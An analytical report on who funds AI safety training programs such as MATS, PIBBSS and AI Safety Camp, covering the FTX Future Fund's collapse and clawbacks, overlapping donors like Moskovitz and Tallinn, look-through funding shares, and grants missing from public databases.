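EffiSciences, where ML4Good began, may have used its $135,000 grant for the first bootcamps, which have no other recorded funder. The grant also covered work on biosecurity and climate change, so the bootcamps probably received only part of it. Counting the full amount as ML4Good funding would lower Coefficient Giving's share of the program's recorded funding from 100 to 90 percent.

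The table leaves out $5 million for the Atlas Fellowship, which offered high school students scholarships and a summer program. The grant's entry doesn't mention AI. Including it would more than quadruple the Future Fund's total, so a much larger figure for the fund's training grants probably includes Atlas. The table also leaves out five grants totaling $204,600 to individuals working on AI safety, because that money didn't go to a program.

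The lists are far from complete. A July 2022 copy has 46 regrants worth about $14.5 million, but the FTX Future Fund reported that its regranters had already made 168 grants and investments, worth about $31 million, by mid-June. The fund also mentioned more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000, totaling at least $60,000, for university students to do summer research and study, mostly in AI safety. None of these is on the list, where the smallest regrant is $25,000.

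### Which grants arrived?

The archived lists show which grants the fund announced, but not whether it paid them. The fund's team resigned on November 11, 2022, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy. The American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023), summarizing a Reuters report, said some university researchers never received the money they were promised, while others were trying to repay grants before anyone ordered them to.

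There is no public list of the unpaid grants. Coefficient Giving asked affected grantees how much the fund had promised them and how much of that they had not received, but it has not published their answers.

The Center for AI Safety had probably received most of the money for ML Safety Scholars before FTX collapsed, because the program ran that summer. The award was for "up to" $490,000, so the final cost could have been lower. AI Safety Camp froze $255,000 of its $290,000 FTX award. It had either already spent the other $35,000 or never received it.

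If the whole award is counted, the Future Fund supplied 31 percent of the camp's recorded unconditional money, and Jaan Tallinn's share falls from 47 to 33 percent. If the camp could use only $35,000 of the award, the Future Fund supplied about 5 percent.

### What share of 2022 training grants did the fund supply?

The 10 percent estimate covers MATS, BlueDot Impact, PIBBSS, AI Safety Camp, ML Safety Scholars and the Berkeley summer residency. In 2022, these programs were awarded $7.06 million by Coefficient Giving, $840,000 by the Future Fund and $568,700 by the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). The 15 percent estimate also includes the four awards that were partly for training.

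Both estimates leave out ERA, which received a 2022 grant of unknown size. They also leave out GovAI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, because their grants mix training with other work.

These percentages understate the Future Fund's importance for most of the year, because they include two Coefficient Giving awards for the third MATS cohort, worth $3.59 million and dated November, the month FTX collapsed. From January to October, the Future Fund supplied 17 percent of the recorded money, or 26 percent with the mixed awards.

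### How could the bankruptcy estate reclaim a gift?

A bankruptcy estate consists of what a bankrupt company owns or can recover for the people it owes. Under section 548 of the US Bankruptcy Code, the estate can recover money that the company gave away in the two years before it filed, if the company was insolvent and received too little in return. A charity gives a donor nothing of similar value in return for a gift, so it may have to return the gift even if it knew nothing about the fraud. The Future Fund made all of its grants within those two years.

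Older gifts were safer from recovery by the FTX estate. In *Habryka's quick takes*, Habryka highlighted court papers about Effective Ventures US, one of two sister charities that then legally housed many effective altruism projects, including the LTFF. The estate recovered everything the charity had received in 2022 but gave up its claim to about $2.7 million from 2018 and 2019. A commenter on the post thought the charity had a much better defense for the 2018 gifts, which were more than four years old when FTX filed for bankruptcy.

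People who had received FTX money through another charity were also better protected. According to the same court papers, they might have extra defenses, and suing many small recipients would cost more than it was worth. A researcher with a stipend from the LTFF was therefore at less risk than the LTFF itself.

The estate wrote to many recipients asking for their money back, and could then negotiate a settlement or sue. According to Open Philanthropy's *FTX Examiner Report*, a summary of a court-appointed examiner's 2024 findings, the estate's lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations and started with the largest. They had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court. They decided that the smallest gifts weren't worth pursuing, though some people with grants under $50,000 had received letters.

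The FTX estate had until November 2024 to sue grant recipients. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains that a letter or negotiation didn't extend the deadline. Recipients were probably safe after that date unless the estate had already sued them or they had signed an agreement to extend it. A commenter in New Zealand pointed out that recipients outside the United States might face longer limits under their own countries' laws.

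### Who had to return money?

Most of the known claims involved organizations that supported training or held money for it.

| Organization | Connection to training | Amount | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective Ventures | Legal home of the LTFF | $26,786,503 | Announced its settlements in December 2023 |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) | Held money for MATS | Unknown | Returned all its FTX funds under a settlement |
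| Center for AI Safety | Ran ML Safety Scholars | $6.5 million | The estate sought information in October 2023 |
| Center for Applied Rationality and Lightcone Infrastructure | Lightcone ran offices for people in the field | About $4 million in grants to Lightcone | The estate sued in May 2024 |

Effective Ventures' *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* explains that the settlement payment equaled everything its American and British charities had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. According to a commenter under Habryka's post, about $750,000 of the American charity's share was for the LTFF and $2.5 million was for the Atlas Fellowship. The $2.5 million is half of the Atlas award on the Future Fund's list. The other half may have gone through a different charity, or Atlas may never have received it.

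Some of the settlement money may have come from a new donor. Effective Ventures wrote that all of it either came from FTX originally or had the support of the donor who gave it. Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was covering the cost. If he was right, Coefficient Giving replaced FTX money that projects had already spent, and the replacement wouldn't appear in the records of its grants to those projects.

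BERI hasn't published the amount it returned. The Future Fund's lists include $100,000 for an operations employee at BERI and $155,000 for a machine learning competition that BERI was to administer. Neither was for MATS, and the lists contain no grant to MATS under any of its names.

The lists may be missing millions of dollars, judging by the estate's claim involving the Center for AI Safety. PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* reports that the estate wanted information about $6.5 million paid to the center. The lists have no entry under the center's name, and the ML Safety Scholars award equals less than 8 percent of that sum. The rest may have paid for research or other work, so it shouldn't be counted as training money without better evidence.

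A fiscal sponsor could face a lawsuit over a project's grants. PacerMonitor's court record, *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024), names both Lightcone and its sponsor, the Center for Applied Rationality. Lightcone had spent almost all of its FTX grants by the time of the collapse, so it couldn't simply return the money.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, was in a much easier position because it hadn't spent most of its $1.25 million grant and had other donors willing to replace it. ARC announced in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that it would return the grant because it believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. By 2024, it had returned the money, minus legal and administrative costs. It acknowledged that the decision was harder for groups that had spent their grants and had few other supporters.

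### What happened to the programs in 2023?

ML Safety Scholars didn't run again that year. On May 1, 2023, a member of its team confirmed this in a comment under *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program* but gave no reason. He later pointed readers to a course that covered only the safety material, took much less time, and paid a much smaller stipend. It required students to know machine learning already, so it didn't replace the program for beginners. The loss of FTX money is an obvious possible cause, but the organizers may have had other plans.

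AI Safety Camp kept running with volunteer organizers. Its December 2022 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was for stipends, so it couldn't replace the frozen FTX money, which had been meant for salaries and an in-person camp.

Coefficient Giving's grants to AI Safety Support were for MATS, so they don't show who paid for the coaching and events that the Future Fund had supported. Coefficient Giving did later fund ML4Good's bootcamps. The Berkeley residency was a single summer program, and it is unclear whether its organizers wanted to repeat it.

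Coefficient Giving also had to decide how much of the gap to fill. It paused most new grants for long-term risks in November 2022, but kept honoring its existing commitments and protecting the groups it already supported from harmful disruption. The pause ended by January 30, 2023. Programs that already had Coefficient Giving's support, such as MATS, were therefore in a stronger position than those that had relied on FTX.

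Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* invited applications from grantees who had never received their FTX money or wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy did not promise to replace the money automatically. Applicants had to meet its usual standard, which was rising because the field now had less money, though Open Philanthropy would also consider the benefits of stability. A commenter suggested guaranteeing grantees against claims from the FTX estate, but a staff member replied that Open Philanthropy didn't expect to offer this.

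The clearest emergency funding on record is the $753,162 that Open Philanthropy gave to help individual Future Fund grantees change careers. Open Philanthropy also invited people working on biosecurity to apply, so the full amount can't be counted as funding for AI safety training. Grants to organizations are listed separately, and readers have to check each one to see whether it replaced FTX money.

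The LTFF had more applicants and less money to give. Bergal and colleagues report that applications rose 30 percent, from an average of 69 a month in 2022 to 90 a month in early 2023. The fund also raised its standards during this period, which made it harder for former FTX grantees to get funding there.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave $628,000 to MATS and PIBBSS in 2023, but neither was on the Future Fund's lists.

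### How does the Future Fund's exit change later shares?

Coefficient Giving's share of grants to the six programs rose from 83 percent in 2022 to 91 percent in 2023, although its giving grew by only 6 percent.

| Funder | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $7,059,775 | $7,459,035 |
| Future Fund | $840,000 | – |
| LTFF | $568,700 | $100,000 |
| SFF | – | $628,000 |
| Total | $8,468,475 | $8,187,035 |
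| Coefficient Giving's share | 83% | 91% |

The rise in Coefficient Giving's share from 83 percent in 2022 to 91 percent in 2023 is poor evidence that it set out to play a larger role. Its share would still have rounded to 91 percent if it had given the same amount in both years, and would have stayed at 83 percent if the Future Fund had given another $840,000.

The total fell by only 3 percent because SFF's new grants replaced much of the lost money. But all the recorded money in 2023 went to MATS, BlueDot and PIBBSS, and none went to the three programs that the Future Fund had supported.

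Returned gifts complicate the 2022 column too. A grant that a program later repaid still counts toward the Future Fund's recorded share, since the fund awarded it. It shouldn't count toward the budget share unless the program spent the money before repaying it. In that case, whoever paid for the settlement covered the program's costs, perhaps a year or more after the students left.

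## Are the funders separate sources of money?

The funders are only partly separate. Most of the recorded money for training comes from two fortunes, that of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and that of Jaan Tallinn. Money from each has reached programs by more than one route, so a fellowship with grants from three funders may have only two donors.

### Who gave money to the Long-Term Future Fund?

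Tallinn gave the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) $2,784,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF): $675,000 and $1,417,000 in the two 2021 rounds, and $692,000 in late 2023. The 2021 awards made up 11 percent of the money in SFF's rounds that year, based on the totals in its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. Adding SFF's 2021 total to the LTFF's grants would count those awards twice.

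Tallinn's gifts made up about 7 percent of the LTFF's money, if the total is the just under $35 million it granted over its lifetime plus the $3.7 million left when it closed. His 2023 award came in a year when the fund was short of money, but it would have covered only about three weeks of grants at the rate the fund had been spending that spring.

Coefficient Giving was a much larger donor, providing 45 percent of the LTFF's funding in 2022. The LTFF also received FTX money that year, so its 2022 grants probably included money from all three of the other funders.

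Tallinn has supported other regranters too. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $530,000 from him in 2024 for the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), whose managing director, Caleb Parikh, also headed the LTFF.

### Who gives money through SFF?

Because SFF itself doesn't distribute any grants, the useful name in each row of its table is the donor's.

Even those names can overstate the number of donors. In the first half of 2020, the discussion website LessWrong received $290,000 from "SFF DAF", $110,000 from Tallinn and $30,000 from Jed McCaleb. A DAF is a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor recommends gifts. SFF's starting money came from Tallinn, so LessWrong's three sources may have been two people, with Tallinn giving 93 percent. (The account paid out more than the $2 million SFF started with, so some of it could have come from someone else.)

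Until 2026, Tallinn provided nearly all the SFF money for training programs. The exceptions were small, such as the $17,000 that McCaleb gave to GovAI in 2021.

In 2026, Moskovitz appears beside Tallinn in 70 of the table's 115 rows. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's application notice for that year had named only Tallinn as the funder and estimated that all the rounds together would give away $20 million to $40 million. If the first amount in each shared row is Tallinn's, the totals are:

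| Donor | Unconditional | Matching pledges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn | $25.1 million | $9.0 million | $34.1 million |
| Moskovitz | $29.0 million | – | $29.0 million |

Moskovitz gave more unconditional money than Tallinn did, in a process that people usually think of as Tallinn's. Tallinn's total alone fits SFF's estimate, while the combined $63.1 million is far above it. This suggests that SFF hadn't planned on Moskovitz's money when it wrote the notice.

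The table gives no reason for his part. The notice allowed for it, since SFF reserved the right to share applications with other interested funders. SFF had also sought more donors the year before, when it published recommendations beyond what Tallinn was funding in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who evaluated applications for SFF in 2026, says the evaluators had more funds available that year but doesn't say where the money came from.

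Very little of Moskovitz's money went to training. The clearest training grants went to AI Safety Camp, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) and two education projects, Lens Academy and Non-Trivial Ventures.

| Program | Tallinn, unconditional | Tallinn, pledge | Moskovitz | Moskovitz's share of unconditional money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | $90,000 | $28,000 | $137,000 | 60% |
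| CBAI | $340,000 | – | $156,000 | 31% |
| Lens Academy | $186,000 | – | $66,000 | 26% |
| Non-Trivial Ventures | $181,000 | $40,000 | $94,000 | 34% |
| Total | $797,000 | $68,000 | $453,000 | 36% |

The $453,000 is less than 2 percent of what Moskovitz gave through SFF. Counting the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory as a training program would add $310,000. He gave nothing through SFF to PIBBSS or GovAI. Both already had large grants from Coefficient Giving, but so did CBAI, which he did fund through SFF.

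CBAI shows how a second funder can make a program look more diversified than it is. Its first SFF award reduced Coefficient Giving's share of the program's recorded funding to 89 percent, but $156,000 of that award came from Coefficient Giving's main donor. If Moskovitz and Tuna supplied all of Coefficient Giving's grants to CBAI, they provided 92 percent of the recorded funding and Tallinn provided 8 percent.

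### How can money be traced through a regranter?

The *look-through share* assigns a regranter's money back to the donors who supplied it:

Look-through share = the donor's direct share + (the regranter's share × the donor's fraction of the regranter's income)

If several regranters funded the program, the part in parentheses is calculated for each one and the results are added. If money passed through two regranters in a row, their fractions are multiplied. To trace an LTFF grant back to Moskovitz and Tuna, for example, one would multiply Coefficient Giving's fraction of the LTFF's income by the couple's fraction of Coefficient Giving's income.

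MATS had $5,366,775 in recorded grants in 2022. Coefficient Giving gave 94.1 percent of that directly, and the LTFF gave the other 5.9 percent through a $316,000 grant in June. The LTFF was not a fully separate source of money, because Coefficient Giving supplied 45 percent of the LTFF's funding.

94.1% + (5.9% × 45%) = 96.8%

In dollars, $142,200 of the LTFF's grant came from Coefficient Giving.

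Although Tallinn has no recorded grant to MATS in 2022, some of his money was in the LTFF pool that funded MATS that year. At his lifetime average of 7 percent, his part of the LTFF's grant was about $23,000, but that average includes his 2023 award, which can't have paid for a 2022 grant. The LTFF paid out $12.16 million between January 2022 and April 2023, according to Bergal and colleagues, and Tallinn's second 2021 award equals 12 percent of that. If the fund spent the whole award in those sixteen months, his part of the MATS grant was about $37,000. Both estimates are less than 1 percent of MATS's recorded funding for the year.

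All of this assumes that every grant from a pool contains the same mix of donors' money. The actual mix could differ. The 45 percent covers the whole year, so if most of Coefficient Giving's money arrived in the autumn, a grant made in June contained a smaller share of it. Donors can also restrict their gifts to certain kinds of project. For MATS, the possible error is small. Coefficient Giving's share would be 94 percent if none of the LTFF grant was its money and 100 percent if all of it was.

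For programs that relied more on the LTFF, the calculation makes a much bigger difference.

| Grants recorded in 2022 | Coefficient Giving's recorded share | Its look-through share |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 94% | 97% |
| PIBBSS | 0% | 45% |
| AI Safety Camp | 0% | 9% |
| The six programs compared in the section on FTX | 83% | 86% |

PIBBSS had only one recorded grant that year, $180,200 from the LTFF, and about $81,000 of it came from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving turned down AI Safety Camp's application in early 2023, but by this calculation it had already supplied almost $33,000 of the stipend money that the LTFF gave the camp in December 2022.

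The 45 percent figure may not hold for other years, because a large gift from one donor, or the lack of one, could greatly change the LTFF's mix of funding sources.

### The new channels of 2026

Three newer grantmakers make the funding harder to trace because each has received, or probably has received, money from people or funds already in the databases.

The largest is Lightcone Commons, a platform on which several donors decide together what to fund. Oliver Habryka, a former LTFF manager whose organization built much of SFF's software, launched it in 2026 and plans a funding round every three months. His announcement included a tentative list of donors for the first round.

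| Donor | Planned amount | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10 million | 41% |
| Dustin Moskovitz | About $5 million | 21% |
| Two anonymous donors | At least $5 million | 21% |
| LTFF | About $2 million | 8% |
| ARM Fund | About $2 million | 8% |
| Two named individuals | About $0.3 million | 1% |

Two of the eight donors, Tallinn and Moskovitz, were to supply 62 percent of the money directly. Tallinn had also given to both of the funds on the list, and Coefficient Giving had given to at least one of them. Tallinn's $10 million depended on the other donors giving a combined $10 million, and Moskovitz's contribution would meet half of that. The donors have since settled the first round's grants, according to Lightcone Commons' *An end-to-end platform for ambitious philanthropy*, so the final amounts may differ from these plans.

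Donors who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to the total each is giving away in the round. Suppose Tallinn and Moskovitz both want a bootcamp to receive $150,000, and nobody else contributes. Tallinn's planned budget is twice Moskovitz's, so Tallinn pays $100,000 and Moskovitz pays $50,000. If Tallinn wants the bootcamp to receive only $90,000, they split the first $90,000 two to one and Moskovitz pays the remaining $60,000 alone. A donor's share of a grant is therefore a poor measure of enthusiasm, because it depends partly on the donor's budget.

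The platform could also lead to double counting. Some people will have budgets for quick grants between rounds. If one of them gives a project $10,000 and the next round recommends the same project, the first $10,000 of the new award goes back into that person's budget. Adding the quick grant to the full award would overstate the project's funding by $10,000. SFF's speculation grants cause the same problem.

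The Transformative AI Fund, which replaces the LTFF, is much smaller. EA Funds started it with a seed grant of about $1 million and is looking for more money. It expects most grants to be below $150,000, so the fund could pay for a bootcamp or a few fellows but not a program the size of MATS. EA Funds doesn't name the source of the seed grant. The LTFF had set aside about $0.9 million of its remaining money for its successor, so most of the seed grant may have come from the LTFF's donors. The donor base would change if the new fund attracted new donors. The fund plans to publish quarterly reports broken down by cause area and grant size, among other things. A breakdown by donor would be more useful for calculating look-through shares.

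BlueDot Impact, the course provider, started making grants in 2026, mostly to individuals and new projects. It had given about $400,000 when it announced plans to increase that tenfold. If Coefficient Giving also gave the $36 million that BlueDot has raised from unexplained sources, nearly all of the $400,000 traces back to Coefficient Giving. If other donors gave the $36 million, Coefficient Giving's share of the grants is between $180,000 and $196,000.

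These grants may also affect estimates of what BlueDot's courses cost. Coefficient Giving's latest award to BlueDot is worth about $8.5 million a year. If BlueDot paid for $4 million of grants out of that, almost half the money recorded as support for a training program would go to grantees instead. BlueDot may have separate money for its grants, which would leave the estimates unaffected.

### Do separate evaluators make up for shared donors?

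An applicant might reasonably object that it doesn't matter much whether two funders share a donor. If their evaluators can reach different decisions with the same donor's money, a program has two real chances of being funded.

There is good evidence that different evaluators make different decisions about the same donor's money. The Center for AI Safety, which ran ML Safety Scholars, received $22,000 of Tallinn's money in SFF's first 2023 round and $909,000 in the second. The center's plans and needs may have changed between rounds, but so did the evaluators, because SFF picks new ones each time. In late 2023, SFF and Lightspeed Grants ran at the same time with separate evaluators, and Tallinn was the largest donor to both. AI Safety Camp is an even clearer case, because Moskovitz funded it through SFF three years after Coefficient Giving had rejected it.

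Donors who share evaluators can also reach different decisions. In 2026, Moskovitz's share of the combined funding ranged from almost nothing to almost everything across the organizations he and Tallinn both funded. It would have been roughly the same for each if he had only been topping up Tallinn's awards. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience received $429,000 from Tallinn, not counting a pledge, and $3,000 from Moskovitz, while the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation received $1,000 from Tallinn and $1,168,000 from Moskovitz. They evidently trusted different evaluators or had different priorities.

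But the funds have some evaluators in common. Parikh ran the LTFF, directs the ARM Fund, advises the Transformative AI Fund and is an evaluator for Lightcone Commons. Mowshowitz is also an evaluator for Lightcone Commons and has been one for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) four times. SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and its 2025 list both include him and two other evaluators. For example, the same person evaluated AI Safety Camp's applications to SFF and the LTFF.

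The evaluators also have little time for a small program. Mowshowitz writes that SFF expected each of them to spend about 30 hours on the 2026 round, which had more than 200 applications, or about nine minutes per application. He spent more time than expected, sometimes several times more in past rounds, and still thought the process "was clearly breaking down". Lightcone Commons lets its evaluators ignore applications outside their areas, which should give them more time for the rest, but a bootcamp may then get a serious reading from only one or two of them.

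Separate evaluators can't protect a program's funding if their shared donor stops giving. The FTX Future Fund's regranters were about as independent as evaluators with a single donor can be, but they all lost their budgets in the same week. SFF and Coefficient Giving are different funders for a program deciding where to apply, even when Moskovitz's money is behind both, but the program could lose funding from both if he stopped giving.

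Donors with separate fortunes may still lose money at the same time. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Manifund founder Austin Chen (2026) suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have a lot of their wealth in AI, and asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies lose around 80 percent of their value within two years. One commenter on a draft reported an estimate of 10 percent from the AI model Claude, but would have guessed higher. If that happened, MATS and AI Safety Camp could both lose their largest donors, even though MATS depends mainly on Coefficient Giving and AI Safety Camp on Tallinn. Another comment was that this might be fine, because money for AI safety would be worth much less then. That could be right about the field as a whole, but a fellowship that had already promised stipends to its next cohort would still need the money.

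## Which cash contributions are missing from the four databases?

The listed funders leave out some grants and publish others late. Several other philanthropic funders publish little or nothing. The known gaps are too small to change who the main funder of MATS is, but they matter more for PIBBSS. Nobody can rule out a large gap for programs that don't publish their donors.

### What do the listed funders leave out?

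The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) reported how much it withheld. The first column below comes from the payout report by Bergal and colleagues, and the second comes from the following payout report, by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues.

| | Jan 2022–Apr 2023 | May 2023–Mar 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid out | $12.16 million | $5.36 million |
| Left out of the public reports | $1.41 million (52 grantees) | $0.53 million (13 grantees) |
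| Portion left out | 12% | 10% |
| Listed without a name | Not reported | $0.79 million (25 grantees) |

Training programs probably received little of the withheld money. In the first period, the fund's public grants to MATS, PIBBSS and AI Safety Camp totaled $668,700, or 6 percent of the money it accounted for publicly. At the same rate, about $88,000 of the withheld money would have gone to those three. The actual amount may be lower, because the fund's policy gave organizations more reason than individuals to accept public reporting of their grants.

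EA Funds, which ran the LTFF, made the reports optional after hearing that some people weren't applying because of them. A fund manager gave the examples of an applicant who worried about future job prospects and one who wanted money for mental health support. Refusing a report would very rarely hurt the chances of an individual or a new organization, but it could slightly lower those of an established organization.

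Some donors objected. One suggested publishing the total for each type of private grant without naming anyone, so that donors could at least see what kind of work they were paying for. The manager liked the idea but wanted grantees to be able to opt out of the totals too.

Under the same policy, managers who were uncomfortable making a private grant with EA Funds' money could ask to pass the application to private donors. A grant made that way would be missing from both the LTFF's database and its total for withheld grants. Bergal and colleagues mention two referrals to other funders, totaling $501,000, but don't give the reason for them or the outcome. The referrals averaged about $250,000, nearly seven times the fund's average grant in that period.

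Grants that don't name the recipient cause a milder problem. Their amount and purpose are still public, so the LTFF's own total is right, but the recipient's total may be too low. One of these grants was a $17,000 stipend for research on the security of new biotechnology. Linchuan Zhang, who evaluated it, had become slightly more skeptical of anonymous grants. Anonymity was meant for sensitive personal matters or dangerous information, and Zhang suspected some grantees now asked for it because having a public funder was annoying. Another manager disagreed. EA Funds says the LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, plans to leave private grants out of its database but include them in its aggregate reports.

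Some Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) entries give an amount but not the receiving charity or the purpose. The 2023 list includes $191,000 for Carey AI Safety Research and $50,900 for Carroll Developmental Interpretability, and both entries have "TBD via Lightspeed Grant announcement" in those two fields. A search of the purpose column for fellowships or courses would miss such entries even if the money had funded one.

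### How late are Coefficient Giving's records?

Coefficient Giving publishes basic information about every grant by default, but doesn't give a total for the exceptions. In its *Public Frequently Asked Questions Institutions*, it asks recipients not to announce a grant until the money arrives, when staff email them to confirm that the grant is public.

An entry probably appears one to four months after approval. Half of US nonprofits wait more than 22 days for payment, and Coefficient Giving typically adds the entry within a few months of making the grant.

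The delays may have been longer before mid-2025, when most grants still had a summary page. According to Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*, the communications team drafted each page, the staff member responsible for the grant approved it, and the recipient sometimes reviewed it. Backlogs held up some pages. Dropping the summaries should have removed this delay.

If grants took three months to appear and Coefficient Giving awarded money evenly through the year, a list read on December 31 would be missing a quarter of that year's grants. Training programs tend to get one or two large awards a year, so the list would probably be missing either none or most of a given program's money for the year.

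The four databases have no matching entry for $5.9 million that MATS received from Coefficient Giving in 2025. Ordinary delay is a poor explanation, because the last of that year's payments arrived in September. It now seems more likely that the money is part of a combined entry or that the grant has not been published.

Other funders can be slower to publish their grants. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, lists the Talos Fellowship, which helps people start careers in European AI policy, among its grants for 2025. But the institute's entry for the $129,000 grant, *Talos Network* (2026), is dated July 17, 2026. Unless that is the date of a revision, the entry appeared at least six and a half months after the award. The institute's *2025 Grants* also covers only "some" of its grants to institutions, so it could have funded other training programs that aren't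 listed there.

### Which other philanthropic funders support training?

Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs funds for them. It directed over $50 million in 2025, but its public Emerging Challenges Fund raised only $1.5 million that year, according to its *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. Longview sends reports on its private funds only to donors, partly so that those funds can support confidential projects.

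The Frontier AI Fund supported 18 organizations in its first nine months. Some worked on "field-building", which can include training. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* page offers the list of grants to people considering a donation of more than $100,000.

Longview's public fund gave $150,000 to the Horizon Institute for Public Service in 2024, the fund's clearest training grant (Longview Philanthropy). Horizon's named funders are therefore Longview and Coefficient Giving, though its total income is unknown.

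A private Longview grant may be hard to recognize even in the recipient's own records. Longview Philanthropy says some of its donors pay through their own foundations or donor-advised funds, so its name may not appear on the payment. MATS's donor list includes gifts from Schwab Charitable and Vanguard Charitable. Nothing links those gifts to Longview, but a gift made on Longview's advice could look the same.

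Longview is also ending the public part of its giving. Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* announces that the fund is closing after granting more than $3.5 million since August 2022. It says that running a public fund takes sustained attention and that Longview is better placed to advise major donors. The LTFF closed the same year. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* concludes that its evaluation of the LTFF doesn't apply to the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new team and a different scope.

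Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit formerly called Polaris Ventures, gave about $30 million in 2025. EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* names only four past grantees, none of them a training program. One is the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems can cooperate. Macroscopic committed $15 million to it in 2021, according to EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*, so some of Macroscopic's money may have reached fellowships through the foundation.

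The Cooperative AI Foundation has paid for places at MATS. Its *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* lists $34,147 for two fellows, but MATS's donor list shows $68,294, exactly twice as much. The smaller number is probably the price of one place, since Ryan Kidd of MATS asked for $35,000 per fellow when he was raising money for the summer 2025 program. Even the larger amount is 0.2 percent of the money recorded for MATS.

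The foundation's support could be much more important for PIBBSS. In 2025, it paid for a special track with room for up to six fellows (PIBBSS), but the amount isn't public. The LTFF paid about $16,700 for each additional PIBBSS fellow in 2023, and Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants came to about $84,000 per fellow if they covered one cohort. At those rates, six places would have cost between $100,000 and $506,000. Adding that to the 2025 records would lower Coefficient Giving's share, excluding Tallinn's pledge, from 99 percent to between 93 and 76 percent.

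PIBBSS also names the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) as a funder, again without an amount. AISTOF pools money from several donors to make quick grants. According to Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund*, it has raised more than $30 million and committed to more than 150 grants. Only 46 projects are visible there, with grants totaling $4.6 million, at most 15 percent of the money raised.

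AISTOF is not known to have funded AI Safety Camp itself, but *Funding case AI Safety Camp 11* reports that it gave $200,000 to the policy project that came out of the camp and that Coefficient Giving also funded. AISTOF's manager, JueYan Zhang, also makes early grants for SFF (Schmidt Sciences' *JueYan Zhang*). AISTOF's donors may be new to the field, but the same person could evaluate an applicant at both funds.

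Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, has no known grants to the programs covered here. Its public AI safety work is mostly research funding. Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn both contributed to the AI Safety Fund, a research fund backed mainly by AI companies (Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*).

Manifund, a funding platform, gives experts budgets to grant as they choose and publishes each grant with the expert's name and often their reasons. Its *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants worth $5.1 million. These include $115,000 for Apart Research, which had received FTX money in 2022 to bring people into AI safety, and $19,000 for a research project from MATS's tenth cohort. The $19,000 may have gone to the fellow rather than to MATS.

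Manifund argues that this openness helps recipients because a public endorsement makes it easier to raise money elsewhere. EA Funds worried that public reports discourage people from applying. Both could be right, since an organization that fundraises every year has more to gain from publicity than a student who needs one stipend.

PIBBSS received $25,000 from a Manifund regranter in December 2025. *Why I funded PIBBSS* describes a $25,000 gift from a regranter who gave only the project's minimum, leaving room for other donors, because PIBBSS already had a large budget. If these were separate grants, they account for nearly all of the $51,000 that PIBBSS reportedly raised through Manifund.

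Kidd wrote that donations through Manifund had paid for about 11 additional MATS fellows, which makes it more likely that the $290,193 listed for MATS went to the program. MATS's own list shows only $18,765 of that amount, in 2024. If the other $271,000 arrived in 2023, Coefficient Giving's share for that year was 88 percent instead of 92.

### Did governments or universities pay?

None of the independent programs covered here has a recorded cash grant from a government. The British government's AI Security Institute and its partners have raised £27 million for the Alignment Project, which has announced its first 60 grants. The partners include Schmidt Sciences, AISTOF, and public bodies from Canada and Australia. The money is for alignment research, so a former fellow could win some of it, but it wouldn't count toward a fellowship's budget. The institute's Challenge Fund, which offers up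 to £200,000 per project, is also for research (AI Security Institute).

Programs often have ties to universities, but the recorded cash usually goes from philanthropic funders to the university or its students. Coefficient Giving paid for the offices of the student groups at Harvard and MIT. Zhang and colleagues describe an LTFF grant of $40,680 for Gabriel Mukobi's tuition at Stanford, where he was doing a master's degree focused on technical AI governance. The fund's managers compared him with MATS graduates who were just good enough to fund, and judged him better at setting his own research direction. He finished early and didn't need the whole amount.

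A university could still have paid a program directly without publishing the payment. The program's accounts would be the best place to look, because universities don't usually list small payments to outside organizations.

### How much could missing money change a funder's share?

Suppose one funder gave 90 percent of the money that public records show for a program. The funder's true share depends on how much of the program's income is unrecorded and how much of that came from the same funder.

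Lowest true share = recorded share × (1 − unrecorded portion of income)

Highest true share = lowest true share + unrecorded portion of income

| Portion of income unrecorded | Funder gave none of it | Funder gave half of it | Funder gave all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 81% | 86% | 91% |
| A quarter | 67.5% | 80% | 92.5% |
| Half | 45% | 70% | 95% |

The unrecorded share is a share of the program's whole income, so the missing sums are larger than they may seem. If the records show $1 million and a quarter of the income is unrecorded, the program received about $1.33 million. The missing $333,000 or so could have come from private donors, companies or course fees.

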